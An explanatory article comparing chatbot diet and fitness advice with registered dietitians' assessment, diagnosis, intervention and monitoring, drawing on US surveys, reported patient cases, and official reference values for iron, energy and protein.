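# AI diet and fitness advice compared with professional nutrition counselling

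## Who gives advice on food and exercise, and what do people ask chatbots?

AI diet and fitness advice is guidance on eating, weight and exercise from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which are conversational programs built on large language models. Professional nutrition counselling comes from dietitians, who hold a regulated or registered qualification in nutrition care. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by February 2026 about one in five US adults were using chatbots for diet and fitness information. People also get such advice from doctors, personal trainers, websites and social media influencers.

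### The human advisers

In the US a dietitian's full title is registered dietitian nutritionist. Since 2024 new entrants have needed a graduate degree, a period of supervised practice and a pass in a national examination. The profession's association, the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, notes in *New Survey Signals National Nutrition Crisis as Misinformation Outpaces Evidence-Based Care* (2026) that continuing education is also required. In many places anyone may use the word "nutritionist" on its own, whatever their training, so a nutritionist may be a university researcher with a doctorate or someone who took a weekend course.

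Doctors are licensed to diagnose disease and prescribe drugs, but most have studied little nutrition. Wesley McWhorter, a Houston dietitian, told the New York Times that dietitians have far more nutrition training than most physicians and offer longer appointments (reprinted in The Star as *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?*, 2026). Julie Bernstein, a 76-year-old vegan in Michigan, told the newspaper that her physician recommended chicken and steak for protein and then, lacking ideas for vegan sources, suggested she ask ChatGPT.

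Personal trainers design and supervise exercise. Most hold a certificate from a private body rather than a government licence, and their courses usually cover only the basics of nutrition. Influencers need no qualification, though some are dietitians. In a 2025 survey by the International Food Information Council, a US nonprofit, 71 percent of Americans expressed high trust in registered dietitian nutritionists and 16 percent in social media influencers (*Amid Nutrition Noise, Americans Trust Registered Dietitians Most, New Research Reveals*). Yet 46 percent of the 1,000 adults in a survey that the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics published in January 2026 had acted on an influencer's nutrition advice. The samples differ, but it seems that many people follow advice from sources they don't trust much.

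Chatbots have no professional qualifications and are not on any professional register. Dawn Clifford, a dietitian and professor at Northern Arizona University, told the New York Times that chatbots lack a professional's training in assessing a health history and using clinical judgment. A spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the company does not design its chatbots to replace medical care.

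### How a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model is a statistical model of text. A company trains it by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it predicts well how a passage continues, then trains it further, partly on people's ratings of answers, to respond to requests. When a user asks for an 1,800-calorie menu, the program splits the conversation into small units called tokens, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Many current models first generate intermediate working, which helps with arithmetic, but they generate it in the same way. The program also predicts the calorie count beside each meal, and takes the figure from a food database or web page only if its maker has connected it to one and it consults that source for the question.

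The quality of a chatbot's answer depends partly on its training text. Nick Tiller, who researches health misinformation at the Lundquist Institute in California, told the New York Times that this text includes books, websites, scientific studies, social media posts and Reddit threads, some of them contradictory or wrong. The answer also depends on what the user has typed, any stored notes from earlier conversations and any records the user has linked. Alex Rawdin, a financial adviser in Philadelphia, asked a chatbot called Tomo to help him lose weight, and it recommended a high-fat, low-carbohydrate keto diet. Several weeks later, he remembered that he has kidney stones and that his doctor wanted him to eat less animal protein. When he told Tomo, it advised him to stop the diet. According to The Star, Rawdin wished it had first asked about his medical history, which a dietitian does before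 giving any advice.

### The products

Most people who ask AI about food use a general chatbot. ChatGPT is the most widely used. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 44 percent said they use ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Microsoft's Copilot and 6 percent Claude.

Some companies have added health modes, which are separate versions of a chatbot that answer health questions and let users connect their medical records. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health. Microsoft introduced Copilot Health in March 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than 230 physicians from 24 countries contributed to its safety and clinical review. People were increasingly using chatbots for health information before these products existed. Rock Health, a venture fund, surveyed 8,000 US adults in December 2025, and 32 percent had used chatbots to find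 health information, up from 16 percent a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. People also don't need a health mode to share medical details. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026, and 41 percent of those who had used AI for health in the past year had uploaded personal medical information such as test results.

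Coaching apps base their advice on data about the user. MyFitnessPal, a food diary, offers AI-generated meal plans, and watches and rings from companies such as Garmin, Fitbit and Oura turn sensor readings into suggestions about training and sleep. Their share of use is still small. In West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)*, 8 percent of people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days had used a nutrition or fitness app with AI, and 17 percent had used a wearable device. By comparison, 61 percent had used general chatbots and 55 percent had used AI summaries in web search.

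### Information, plans and treatment

Advice on food and exercise can be general information, a plan for one person, or treatment of a condition. General information, such as how much protein lentils contain, is the same for everyone. A plan sets targets, menus or workouts for one person's goals, but it is generic if nobody has assessed that person, even if it looks personal. Treatment changes the diet to manage a diagnosed disease such as diabetes or kidney disease, and is called medical nutrition therapy when a dietitian provides it individually.

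People ask chatbots for both general information about food and personal diet and exercise plans. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from January 2026 by the user's purpose. General health information made up just over 40 percent of the conversations, and 9.7 percent of that group concerned healthy eating, supplements and food safety. Fitness, lifestyle and coaching, the category closest to a plan for one person, accounted for 9 percent of queries, according to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*. The most common topic in that category was tailored meal plans, calorie targets and nutrition advice for specific goals (26.6 percent), followed by strength training (13.4 percent). Plans for running, cycling and other endurance exercise made up 4.9 percent. Multiplying these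 shares gives about 4 percent of Copilot's health conversations for general questions about food, and a little over 2 percent for requests for personal nutrition plans or targets.

The true share of personal requests is probably higher. Costa-Gomes and colleagues caution that people may phrase a personal worry as a general question, and someone who asks what a low-potassium diet includes may well have kidney disease. Requests for meal plans can also involve medical treatment. Vanessa Crain, a kindergarten teacher in Florida with heart disease, had Claude plan her weekly meals around the DASH diet, a heart-healthy eating pattern her cardiologist had recommended. Rawdin asked only for help with weight loss, but his kidney stones made the choice of diet a medical question.

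For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to February 2026, a period that runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Another company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the safety of the health answers twice, once on the conversation alone and once with a profile of what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations. On the conversation alone, it rated 28 to 38 percent of fitness and lifestyle conversations high-risk, depending on the country. With the profile, the range was 55 to 68 percent, the largest rise of any category in all four countries. A fasting plan that suits a healthy adult can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. The size of the rise is more useful than the levels themselves, which need caution because a model did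 the scoring and because the comparison covers only users with earlier health disclosures, whose conversations were riskier than average to begin with.

### How many people ask about food and exercise

The best US figure comes from Pew's February 2026 survey, in which about half of adults (49 percent) said they use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 20 percent said they use them for diet and fitness information. The 20 percent is a share of all 5,119 adults surveyed, according to the detailed results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), though Good Morning America mistakenly reported it as a share of chatbot users. Among the 2,605 who use chatbots, 40 percent use them for diet and fitness information, about the same as for medical advice (42 percent). Thirty percent of all adults under 30 ask chatbots about diet and fitness, compared with only 7 percent of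 those aged 65 and over, according to a chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

Food and exercise are among the most common topics for people who use AI for health. The polling company Gallup and the nonprofit West Health surveyed more than 5,500 US adults between October 27 and December 22, 2025. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that a quarter had used AI for health information or advice. Of those who had done so in the past 30 days, 59 percent had asked about nutrition or exercise and 58 percent about physical symptoms. An Associated Press story carried by PBS (2026) gives the quarter as the share who had used AI this way in the past 30 days. If so, roughly 15 percent of all adults had recently asked AI about nutrition or exercise, which is consistent with Pew's figure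 of 20 percent who ever do.

Other surveys have produced higher numbers. In a Harris Poll described in Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026), 26 percent of Americans had used AI for advice about nutrition, lifestyle habits and physical activity, a wider category than Pew's. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics reported that one in three adults had used an AI tool to make a nutrition or weight-loss plan. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's lower figure, since making a plan is a narrower activity than getting information. Pew's estimate deserves more weight because its sample was five times as large and because the Academy, which represents dietitians, released its figure to launch a publicity campaign for them.

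Surveys count a person as a user for every subject they ask about, however rarely, while conversation logs show how often each subject comes up. Nutrition and exercise can therefore be the most common subject among recent AI health users even though fitness and lifestyle coaching makes up only 9 percent of Copilot's health queries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted donated ChatGPT histories into the same categories and found that coaching made up 16.8 percent of health conversations in the Indian part of the data and 17.6 percent in the Pakistani part. Their volunteers in both countries were mostly young and male, and young people asked more about fitness, so these are not national rates.

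About as many US adults now use AI as social media for health information of all kinds. KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026, and 29 percent said they use AI for this purpose at least monthly, up from 17 percent in June 2024, while 31 percent said they use social media. Professionals and search engines remain far more common sources. In KFF's poll two months earlier, 80 percent of adults had sought health advice from a professional in the past year, 68 percent from a search engine and 32 percent from AI.

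### Why people ask a chatbot

The large surveys asked why people use AI for health in general, not for food in particular. Among AI health users in KFF's March poll, the most common major reason was getting quick or immediate information (65 percent), followed by wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41 percent) and feeling more comfortable asking in private (36 percent). Cost was a major reason for 19 percent of users overall and 32 percent of those with household incomes below $40,000. Having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for 18 percent overall and 38 percent of those under 30.

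Cost looks more important in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. In that survey, 34 percent of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 22 percent, or about two-thirds of those users, did so to get information at little or no cost. Much of the gap with KFF's results comes from the wording, because KFF asked whether people could not afford to see a provider, and people with good insurance may still want free information.

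More than 500 readers wrote to the New York Times about using chatbots for nutrition, and most were pleased. Some valued getting support within seconds, at any hour, without an appointment or fee. Because these readers chose to write in, their satisfaction is not evidence of how users in general fare. Lisa Oldson, an obesity physician at Northwestern University, told the newspaper that the mental load of deciding what to eat is often the hardest part of eating well, and a chatbot can take over much of that planning.

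Most people use AI alongside professional care. Of recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey, 59 percent had used it to do their own research before seeing a doctor and 56 percent had done so afterwards. But 14 percent said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese estimate that this represents 14 million US adults, which seems too high because recent users make up a quarter of the adult population, and 14 percent of that is between nine and ten million.

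## What must a dietitian do before and after giving advice?

Dietitians in the US work through four steps with each client: assessment, diagnosis, intervention, and monitoring with evaluation. The profession adopted this method, the Nutrition Care Process, as standard practice in 2003, according to the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *Nutrition Care Process Overview*. The Academy's 2024 practice standards require registered dietitian nutritionists to use it in every setting.

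The process sets the order of the work but leaves the advice to the dietitian's judgment, so two people with the same weight and goal may get different diets. The steps also overlap. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *Nutrition Care Process* explains that a dietitian may spot a likely problem, and may begin to treat it, while still taking the history.

### Assessment

The dietitian gathers a food history, a personal and medical history, body measurements, test results and physical signs. The food history starts with what the client eats and drinks, usually from a recall of the previous day or a diary covering several days. The dietitian also asks about supplements, allergies, past diets, exercise and eating behaviour, including bingeing, purging and severe restriction, because a weight-loss plan can worsen an eating disorder. Questions about money and cooking facilities are needed too,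 because someone with a tight budget and only a microwave can't follow a menu of baked salmon and roast vegetables.

Medicines can change which foods are safe. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, works less well if the patient suddenly eats much more spinach or kale, which are rich in vitamin K. Some common blood pressure drugs make the body retain potassium. Advice to eat more potassium-rich foods, such as bananas and potatoes, is sound for most people with high blood pressure but can be risky for patients on those drugs, especially if their kidneys work poorly.

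Body measurements include height, weight and any recent change in weight. A client who has lost eight kilograms without trying needs to see a doctor before anyone sets a calorie target. Test results might cover blood glucose, cholesterol and kidney function. Physical signs include wasted muscle, swollen ankles and thinning hair.

Someone who asks only for help with weight loss should get the same broad assessment. Raynor, Morgan-Bathke and colleagues (2023), in *Position of the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics*, advise dietitians to ask about all the client's presenting problems. The answers can reveal poor mental health, a physical limitation or a shortage of food at home, and the dietitian can then refer the client to a psychologist, a physical therapist or a food assistance programme.

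### Diagnosis

In a nutrition diagnosis, a dietitian identifies a problem that they can treat, whereas a doctor diagnoses a disease, such as high blood pressure. The dietitian states the problem, its cause and the signs that support it in one sentence, for example: "Excessive sodium intake, related to living on instant noodles in a room with no stove, as evidenced by a food diary averaging 4,200 milligrams of sodium a day."

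The cause usually determines the remedy. This client may already know that instant noodles are salty, so a leaflet about salt would change little, but a list of cheap low-salt meals made with a kettle or microwave might help. The dietitian can measure the signs again later, in this case the sodium in a new food diary.

Writing down all three parts also lets a colleague check the reasoning. The Academy and a group of dietitians at US Veterans Affairs developed an audit tool, NCP QUEST, for this purpose. Auditors use it to check whether a dietitian's notes state the cause explicitly and whether they include results from follow-up visits.

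### Intervention and monitoring

The dietitian and the client next agree on goals and a plan. The plan may include changes to what the client eats, education, help with changing a habit, or the involvement of other professionals. For adults who want to lose weight, Raynor and colleagues recommend that dietitians explain that many eating patterns can work, set calories from the client's estimated or measured needs, and make sure the diet still supplies enough nutrients. If physical activity advice goes beyond the dietitian's training, an exercise practitioner should give it.

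They also recommend at least five sessions, if that is feasible and the client wants them, and a programme that lasts at least a year. After that, the dietitian should contact the client at least every three months for as long as the client wishes. These numbers are based on low-certainty evidence from a review of 65 controlled trials. But there is good reason to stay in touch, because the benefits had generally shrunk by three months after the programmes ended.

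At each follow-up, the dietitian measures the signs again and compares them with the goal. If nothing has changed, the dietitian needs to find out whether the client followed the plan. If they did, the calorie estimate or the diagnosis was probably wrong. If they didn't, the plan may have been too expensive or too hard to keep up.

Without monitoring, a harmful diet can continue for months. Shelley Wood, a dietitian in San Jose, California, described a patient with bloating and stomach pain who, after many conversations with ChatGPT, was eating only papaya, spinach, chicken and eggs. According to The Star, the patient kept to this diet for months, lost a worrying amount of weight, and had fatigue and hair loss. Regular weighing would probably have revealed the problem much earlier.

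### Professional duties in the US, the UK and Australia

The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *Code of Ethics for the Nutrition and Dietetics Profession* (2018) also sets duties that apply at every step. Dietitians must work within their areas of competence and refer clients whose needs go beyond them. They must keep developing their expertise, document their services accurately, protect clients' confidentiality and disclose any financial interest in a product they recommend.

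The UK rules are more detailed about consent and records. The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), the statutory regulator, lists them in *The standards of proficiency for dietitians*, which took effect in September 2023. Dietitians must be able to obtain voluntary, informed consent and consider whether the client has the mental capacity to give it. They record their reasons for starting, changing or stopping a treatment. They must also make reasoned decisions about whether to accept a request, so a dietitian can refuse to write an 800-calorie diet for a thin teenager.

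According to Dietitians Australia's *Consumer rights and responsibilities*, Australian clients have a right to enough clear information to make a decision, and to a referral if they ask for another opinion. Their dietitians must continue their professional learning and have recent hours of practice.

The three countries enforce similar duties in quite different ways. In the UK it is illegal to use the title "dietitian" without registering with the HCPC. Dietitians must declare at every renewal that they still meet the standards for their area of work. If someone questions a dietitian's practice, the HCPC considers these standards when it decides what action to take, which can include removing the dietitian from the register.

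In Australia, the profession regulates itself. Dietitians Australia, the professional association, issues the Accredited Practising Dietitian credential and audits a random selection of holders each year. Complaints go through a council, and the association's board appoints its seven voting members (Dietitians Australia, *Dietitian and Nutritionist Regulatory Council*).

In the US, many states license dietitians, though the rules vary. The profession's code of ethics covers all members of the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics and everyone who holds the national credential. People who break it can face corrective action under the Academy's *Disciplinary and Ethics Complaints Policy*.

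### The kidney stone case

Alex Rawdin of Philadelphia followed a keto diet on the chatbot Tomo's recommendation. A dietitian assessing him would have asked about past illnesses and about dietary advice from other clinicians. In answering either question, he could have mentioned his kidney stones and his doctor's instruction to limit animal protein.

Assessment should therefore have caught the problem, though it isn't foolproof. Rawdin had forgotten the instruction, and he might have answered no to a general question about his health. But a dietitian asks separately about illnesses, operations and medicines, and often has a referral letter or medical record.

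The dietitian would then need to know what is causing the stones, because the right diet depends on the cause. In *Evaluating a Guideline-Integrated Clinical Interaction Framework Vs a Standard Large Language Model*, Jin Ye and colleagues (2026) note that European and Canadian guidelines recommend tests for people with recurrent or high-risk stones, usually including a 24-hour urine collection. High calcium together with high sodium in the urine points to too much salt. High oxalate can come from foods such as spinach and nuts, and low citrate often goes with eating too little fruit and vegetables. Eating a lot of animal protein makes urine more acidic and lowers its citrate, which encourages some kinds of stone, so a keto diet rich in meat was a poor choice for Rawdin.

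The newspaper did not report his weight or test results, so the remaining steps use invented details. The nutrition diagnosis might be "excessive energy intake, related to skipped lunches and large restaurant dinners, as evidenced by a week's food diary and a gain of six kilograms in two years." The intervention could be to cut calories modestly, replace some of the meat with beans and lentils, eat less salt and drink more water. The plan would keep dairy foods, because too little dietary calcium can make the most common kind of stone more likely.

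Monitoring would cover his weight, food diary and a repeat urine test, because a diet can reduce weight while raising the risk of new stones. A follow-up visit after two or three weeks would also have given him another chance to mention the stones if he had forgotten the first time.

### Which of these duties could a chatbot meet?

A chatbot could do much of the assessment by asking questions. A developer can instruct it to ask about illnesses, medicines, allergies, budget and cooking facilities before it produces a plan. It could also set out several options, ask which the user prefers, and recommend seeing a doctor when an answer suggests disease. Tomo advised Rawdin to stop the diet as soon as he mentioned his kidney stones, so the main fault was that it had not asked about them earlier.

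Ye and colleagues tested how much better a chatbot does with structured instructions. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they gave GPT-5.1 thirty invented kidney stone cases, each with a medical history and urine results. Eight cases involved a condition such as heart failure or pregnancy that can make standard advice unsafe. The researchers ran each case once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to interpret the urine results, follow the guidelines and check for other conditions.

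Three reviewers rated the advice without knowing which prompt had produced each answer. They rated all 30 answers safe with the instructions, compared with 25 without them. When the team reworded the cases as questions a patient might type, 30 answers were rated safe with the instructions and 27 without. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The instructions clearly improved how well the advice matched the urine results, and the median score rose from 3 to 5 out of 5 in the first experiment. But the researchers supplied the history and the results every time, so they did not test whether the chatbot would have asked for them.

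Some duties require measurement, but a chatbot can't collect urine, draw blood or feel for wasted muscle. It depends on the user to get tests and enter the results, which it may also misread. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Support Dietetic Practice* (2025), a review from the University of Sydney, describes a 2024 study in which ChatGPT-4 failed to address 30 percent of the abnormal calcium and citrate values in urine results. A dietitian on a video call can't examine a client by hand either, but can arrange a missing test or ask a doctor to order it. Raynor and colleagues accept remote sessions, though they think some in-person contact may improve outcomes.

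Chatbots can already do simple follow-up. Andrew Weir, a kindergarten teacher in Colorado, has ChatGPT warn him each Friday about doughnuts at work, and he told the New York Times that he now eats fewer sweets. Monitoring also requires comparing new measurements with old ones and changing the plan if necessary. A chatbot could do this for a user who keeps reporting accurate measurements. If the user stops writing, a dietitian can call, while a general chatbot usually waits for the next message.

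The Sydney reviewers examined 97 studies of AI tools, including chatbots, image recognition and recommendation software, published up to August 2024. Only ten described technology that could support all four steps of the process, and just one focused specifically on nutrition diagnosis.

Other duties require a person who can be held accountable. Under the HCPC standards, UK dietitians are personally responsible for their decisions and must be able to justify them. A chatbot can generate a justification for almost any plan, but it has no registration to lose and no ethics committee can discipline it. It can also display a consent form, but it has no professional duty to make sure the user understood the form.

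### Do real consultations meet the standard?

Judging chatbots against a written standard may seem unfair if busy professionals don't always meet it themselves, but the evidence on whether they do is mostly indirect. Ye and colleagues note that detailed dietary counselling is difficult in busy clinics, and that many kidney stone patients receive only general advice, such as to drink more. They are describing stone care as a whole, though, rather than dietitians in particular. The person who sent Julie Bernstein to ChatGPT for vegan protein ideas was also a physician, not a dietitian.

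Dietitians can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate information. The Sydney reviewers describe a study of a computer program that used fifty fixed rules to diagnose nutrition problems. The program identified protein-energy malnutrition, a lack of protein and calories, with 100 percent accuracy and did better than the human dietitian in the comparison. The study covered only one type of problem, and the program relied on assessment data that a dietitian had entered. Still, the result suggests that software can match or beat a dietitian at diagnosis once someone has collected the right information.

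Enforcement also has gaps. Regulators and ethics committees act largely on complaints, so they may never learn of a rushed assessment that causes no obvious harm. Australia's random audits cover some, but not all, of the dietitians nobody has complained about.

The written standard is therefore a better guide to what safe advice requires than to what clients usually receive. To find out whether a chatbot does better or worse than ordinary care, researchers would need to compare its advice with recordings or notes of real consultations. Clients can still complain about a dietitian who doesn't meet the standard. If a UK dietitian had recommended keto without asking about kidney stones, Rawdin could have reported them to the HCPC, which could have checked the notes for the "thorough, sensitive and detailed assessment" that its standards require. No professional register covers Tomo, which did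 not respond to the New York Times's request for comment.

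## How much should a person eat, and how exact is the answer?

Official values exist for most nutrients, but they describe groups rather than individuals, and authorities disagree about some of them. For a healthy 70 kg adult, US figures support protein targets from 56 to 112 grams a day, and even 210 grams can fall within an accepted range. Energy needs are also uncertain, since the current US equations predict them only to within about 470 calories a day for 95 percent of women and about 670 for 95 percent of men. A diet plan can therefore differ from an official figure without being wrong.

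### How committees set reference intakes

Expert committees at the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, set the reference intakes for the US and Canada. For each nutrient, a committee first decides what an adequate intake should achieve. That choice affects the amount it sets. For example, preventing scurvy takes less vitamin C than filling the body's stores.

The committee then estimates the average requirement, the intake that meets the needs of half the healthy people of a given age and sex. This is a poor target for one person, who has an even chance of needing more. The recommended allowance meets the needs of 97 to 98 percent of the group, so it is the usual daily goal for an individual. If requirements follow a bell curve, the Institute of Medicine's *Introduction to Dietary Reference Intakes* gives this formula:

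recommended allowance = average requirement + (2 × standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how much requirements vary between people. Committees often lack the data to calculate it, in which case they usually assume 10 percent of the average requirement, making the allowance 1.2 times the average. For vitamin B12, for example, adults have an average requirement of 2.0 micrograms and an allowance of 2.4. The 10 percent comes largely from studies of how much resting energy use varies between people, so for many vitamins and minerals the safety margin is an educated guess.

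Someone who eats less than the allowance is not necessarily deficient. The risk of getting too little is 50 percent at the average requirement and falls to 2 or 3 percent at the allowance. The values also refer to average intake over time, so a single day's menu that is low in iron does no harm.

When a committee can't estimate an average requirement, it sets an adequate intake instead, based on limited experiments or on what healthy people eat. The adult value for vitamin K is an adequate intake. For most nutrients in the first six months of life, the adequate intake is the average amount that breastfed babies get from milk. People can use an adequate intake as a goal, but it is less certain than an allowance and may be well above what they need.

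The upper limit is the highest usual intake that is likely to be safe for almost everyone. It is not a target, and healthy people have no established reason to eat more than the allowance. Some nutrients, including protein and vitamin K, have no upper limit because the data are too limited to set one, so the lack of a limit does not mean that very large amounts are safe.

These values are for healthy people. The Institute of Medicine leaves it to qualified professionals to adapt them for patients whose disease changes what they need.

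### Why the formula fails for iron

The formula doesn't work for iron in menstruating women because a minority lose far more blood than the rest. The Institute of Medicine's *Dietary Reference Intakes for Vitamin A, Vitamin K, Arsenic, Boron, Chromium, Copper* (2001) used Swedish data in which the median loss was 30 millilitres per cycle, but 5 percent of women lost more than 118. The committee therefore simulated a large population of women, drew each woman's menstrual and other iron losses at random from realistic distributions, and added them up.

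The median woman lost about 1.4 mg of iron a day. The committee assumed that the body absorbs 18 percent of the iron in food, so the average requirement, the amount she needs to eat to replace that loss, is 8.1 mg. The committee set the allowance at 18 mg, rounded up from the 17.5 mg that covered 97.5 percent of the simulated women. Multiplying the average requirement by 1.2 would have given only 9.7 mg, and a quarter of the simulated women needed more than 10.2 mg.

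In the simulation, 14.8 mg of iron a day was enough for 95 percent of women, and covering the last few takes a lot more. A menu with 15 mg a day falls 3 mg short of the 18 mg allowance but would still meet most women's needs. A dietitian can narrow the estimate by asking about periods and contraception, because a woman's menstrual losses are similar from one cycle to the next, the pill reduces them, and some intrauterine devices increase them.

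European and UK authorities have set different allowances for iron:

| Authority | Men (mg a day) | Menstruating women (mg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| US and Canada | 8 | 18 |
| European Union | 11 | 16 |
| UK | 8.7 | 14.8 |

The US and European committees agree that the average man needs 6 mg of iron a day. Their allowances for men differ because the European committee assumed that men absorb less of the iron in food (16 percent) and allowed for more variation between men. The European allowance for women covers 95 percent of them instead of 97.5 percent. The UK committee, which set its values in 1991, accepted that women with very heavy periods might need supplements. A plan with 16 mg of iron a day would meet the European and UK allowances for women but not the US one.

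### Acceptable ranges for protein, fat and carbohydrate

Protein, fat and carbohydrate all supply energy, so committees also set an acceptable range for each as a share of calories. For adults, the ranges are 10 to 35 percent for protein, 20 to 35 percent for fat and 45 to 65 percent for carbohydrate. The committee that set them in the early 2000s reasoned that eating above a range could raise the risk of chronic disease, and that eating outside it could leave people short of essential nutrients.

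The evidence for the exact boundaries of the macronutrient ranges is weak. The National Academies' *Rethinking the Acceptable Macronutrient Distribution Range for the 21st Century* (2024) says the original committee did not document well how strong its evidence was. The risk to someone whose diet is just outside a range is hard to predict. The ranges also largely ignore quality, so oats and table sugar both count as carbohydrate. The National Academies now suggest using the other reference values, and say that anyone who keeps using the ranges should know their limitations.

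A keto diet typically gets at least 70 percent of its energy from fat, twice the top of the range. But the federal government's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* state that a lower-carbohydrate diet may help people with certain chronic diseases, and advise them to choose one with a health professional's help.

### Predicting energy needs

Energy has no recommended allowance, because an intake high enough for 97 percent of people would make almost all of them gain weight. The National Academies' *Dietary Reference Intakes for Energy* (2023) instead gives equations that predict how many calories will keep a person's weight steady. The committee built them from 8,600 measurements of energy use in people of all ages. Volunteers drank water containing traceable forms of hydrogen and oxygen. Researchers measured how quickly these left the body, then used the rates to calculate how much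 carbon dioxide the volunteers produced and how much energy they used.

There are separate equations for men and women and for four levels of activity. For a woman in the second-lowest level, "low active", the equation is:

calories a day = 575.77 − (7.01 × age in years) + (6.60 × height in cm) + (12.14 × weight in kg)

A 22-year-old woman who is 165 cm tall and weighs 63 kg has a predicted need of 2,275 calories a day. The National Academies put the standard error of a prediction for one person at 241 calories for women and 342 for men. They therefore expect 95 percent of women with her age, size and activity level to need between 1,803 and 2,747 calories.

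Choosing the wrong activity level adds to the error. The same woman's estimate would be 2,112 calories as "inactive", 2,413 as "active" and 2,645 as "very active". The committee found no reliable tool for placing an individual in the right category, and knowing whether someone meets public exercise guidelines isn't enough to determine it. A chatbot that asks only "How active are you?" has little information to work with, although a dietitian who asks about work, travel and sport also has to make a judgment.

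This uncertainty can greatly change the effect of a weight-loss diet. Suppose a chatbot or dietitian subtracts 500 calories from the young woman's predicted requirement to set a daily target of 1,775. If her true requirement is 1,803, she will lose almost no weight. If it is 2,747, she will eat nearly 1,000 calories a day less than she needs, about twice the intended cut.

Regular weighing shows whether to raise or lower the target. A food diary is much less useful for this because people often record less than they eat.

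### Protein for a 70 kg adult

Researchers usually estimate protein requirements from nitrogen balance. Protein is about 16 percent nitrogen, so they feed volunteers different amounts of protein and measure the nitrogen that leaves the body, mainly in urine. An adult who loses as much nitrogen as they eat is in balance, and the requirement is the lowest protein intake that achieves this.

*Meta-analysis of nitrogen balance studies for estimating protein requirements in healthy adults* put the median requirement at 105 mg of nitrogen per kilogram of body weight a day, with 132 mg covering 97.5 percent of people. Multiplying by 6.25 converts these to 0.66 and 0.83 grams of protein. The National Academies' *Protein and Amino Acids* gives the same average requirement, 0.66 grams per kilogram, and a recommended allowance of 0.80.

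The table applies the US figures to a healthy 70 kg adult who eats 2,400 calories a day. The equations predict roughly that amount for an inactive 40-year-old man of that weight who is 175 cm tall. A gram of protein supplies about 4 calories, so 10 percent of the day's calories is 240 calories, or 60 grams of protein.

| Standard | Value | Protein a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average requirement | 0.66 g/kg | 46 g |
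| Recommended allowance | 0.80 g/kg | 56 g |
| Acceptable range | 10 to 35 percent of energy | 60 to 210 g |
| 2025–2030 dietary guidelines | 1.2 to 1.6 g/kg | 84 to 112 g |
| Upper limit | None set | None |

These standards can conflict. If he eats 56 grams, he meets the allowance but gets only 9.3 percent of his energy from protein, which is below the acceptable range. For a 120 kg person dieting on 1,800 calories, 1.6 grams per kilogram comes to 192 grams, or 43 percent of energy, which is well above the range. The guidelines recommend adjusting the protein goal to calorie needs but don't explain how.

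Several protein targets are reasonable for the 70 kg adult. Sixty grams meets both the allowance and the acceptable range, and 100 grams also fits the new guidelines. At 150 grams he would exceed the guidelines but stay within the acceptable range. The National Academies consider the risk of harm from too much protein in food very low, but describe the evidence on kidney stones and bone loss as conflicting.

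### The dispute over the new protein figure

For decades, according to PBS, the US dietary guidelines and other sources recommended 0.8 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day. The new guidelines, which the US departments of health and agriculture published in January 2026, recommend 50 to 100 percent more. Oklahoma State University Extension points out that the recommended allowance is still 0.8 grams, so Americans now have two official figures.

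The case for more protein starts with a weakness of nitrogen balance, which shows only how much protein an adult needs to avoid losing body protein. The best amount for building muscle or losing weight may be higher, and older adults may also need more. According to the guidelines, more than 70 percent of American adults are overweight or obese, so a target that helps with weight management could be useful to most of the population.

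Stefan Pasiakos of the Pennington Biomedical Research Center and his co-authors accept the evidence on weight management but reject a higher protein target for everyone. In the American Society for Nutrition's *Authors review the evidence behind updated protein guidance* (2026), Pasiakos argues that what is best for one part of the population should not become the standard for all without sufficient evidence. Many overweight people are not trying to lose weight, and the guidelines also cover thin people. The National Academies went further, advising no extra protein for healthy adults who do strength or endurance training. That advice is about twenty years old, so it deserves less weight than a review of current research.

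Christopher Gardner, a nutrition researcher at Stanford University, told PBS that the new protein goal would increase sales of protein-enriched packaged foods just as the government was telling people to eat whole foods. Many Americans already eat close to 1.2 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight, so the lower end of the goal requires little change for them.

A related complaint is that the guidelines' advice on protein foods and dairy conflicts with their own limit on saturated fat, still 10 percent of calories. A commentator in Fortune (2026) planned a typical menu from the new advice, and it went well over the limit. On 2,000 calories a day, the limit is about 22 grams. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain roughly 21, which leaves almost nothing for meat, eggs or cheese. People can stay within the limit, but they have to plan meals around fish, beans and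 cooking oils low in saturated fat.

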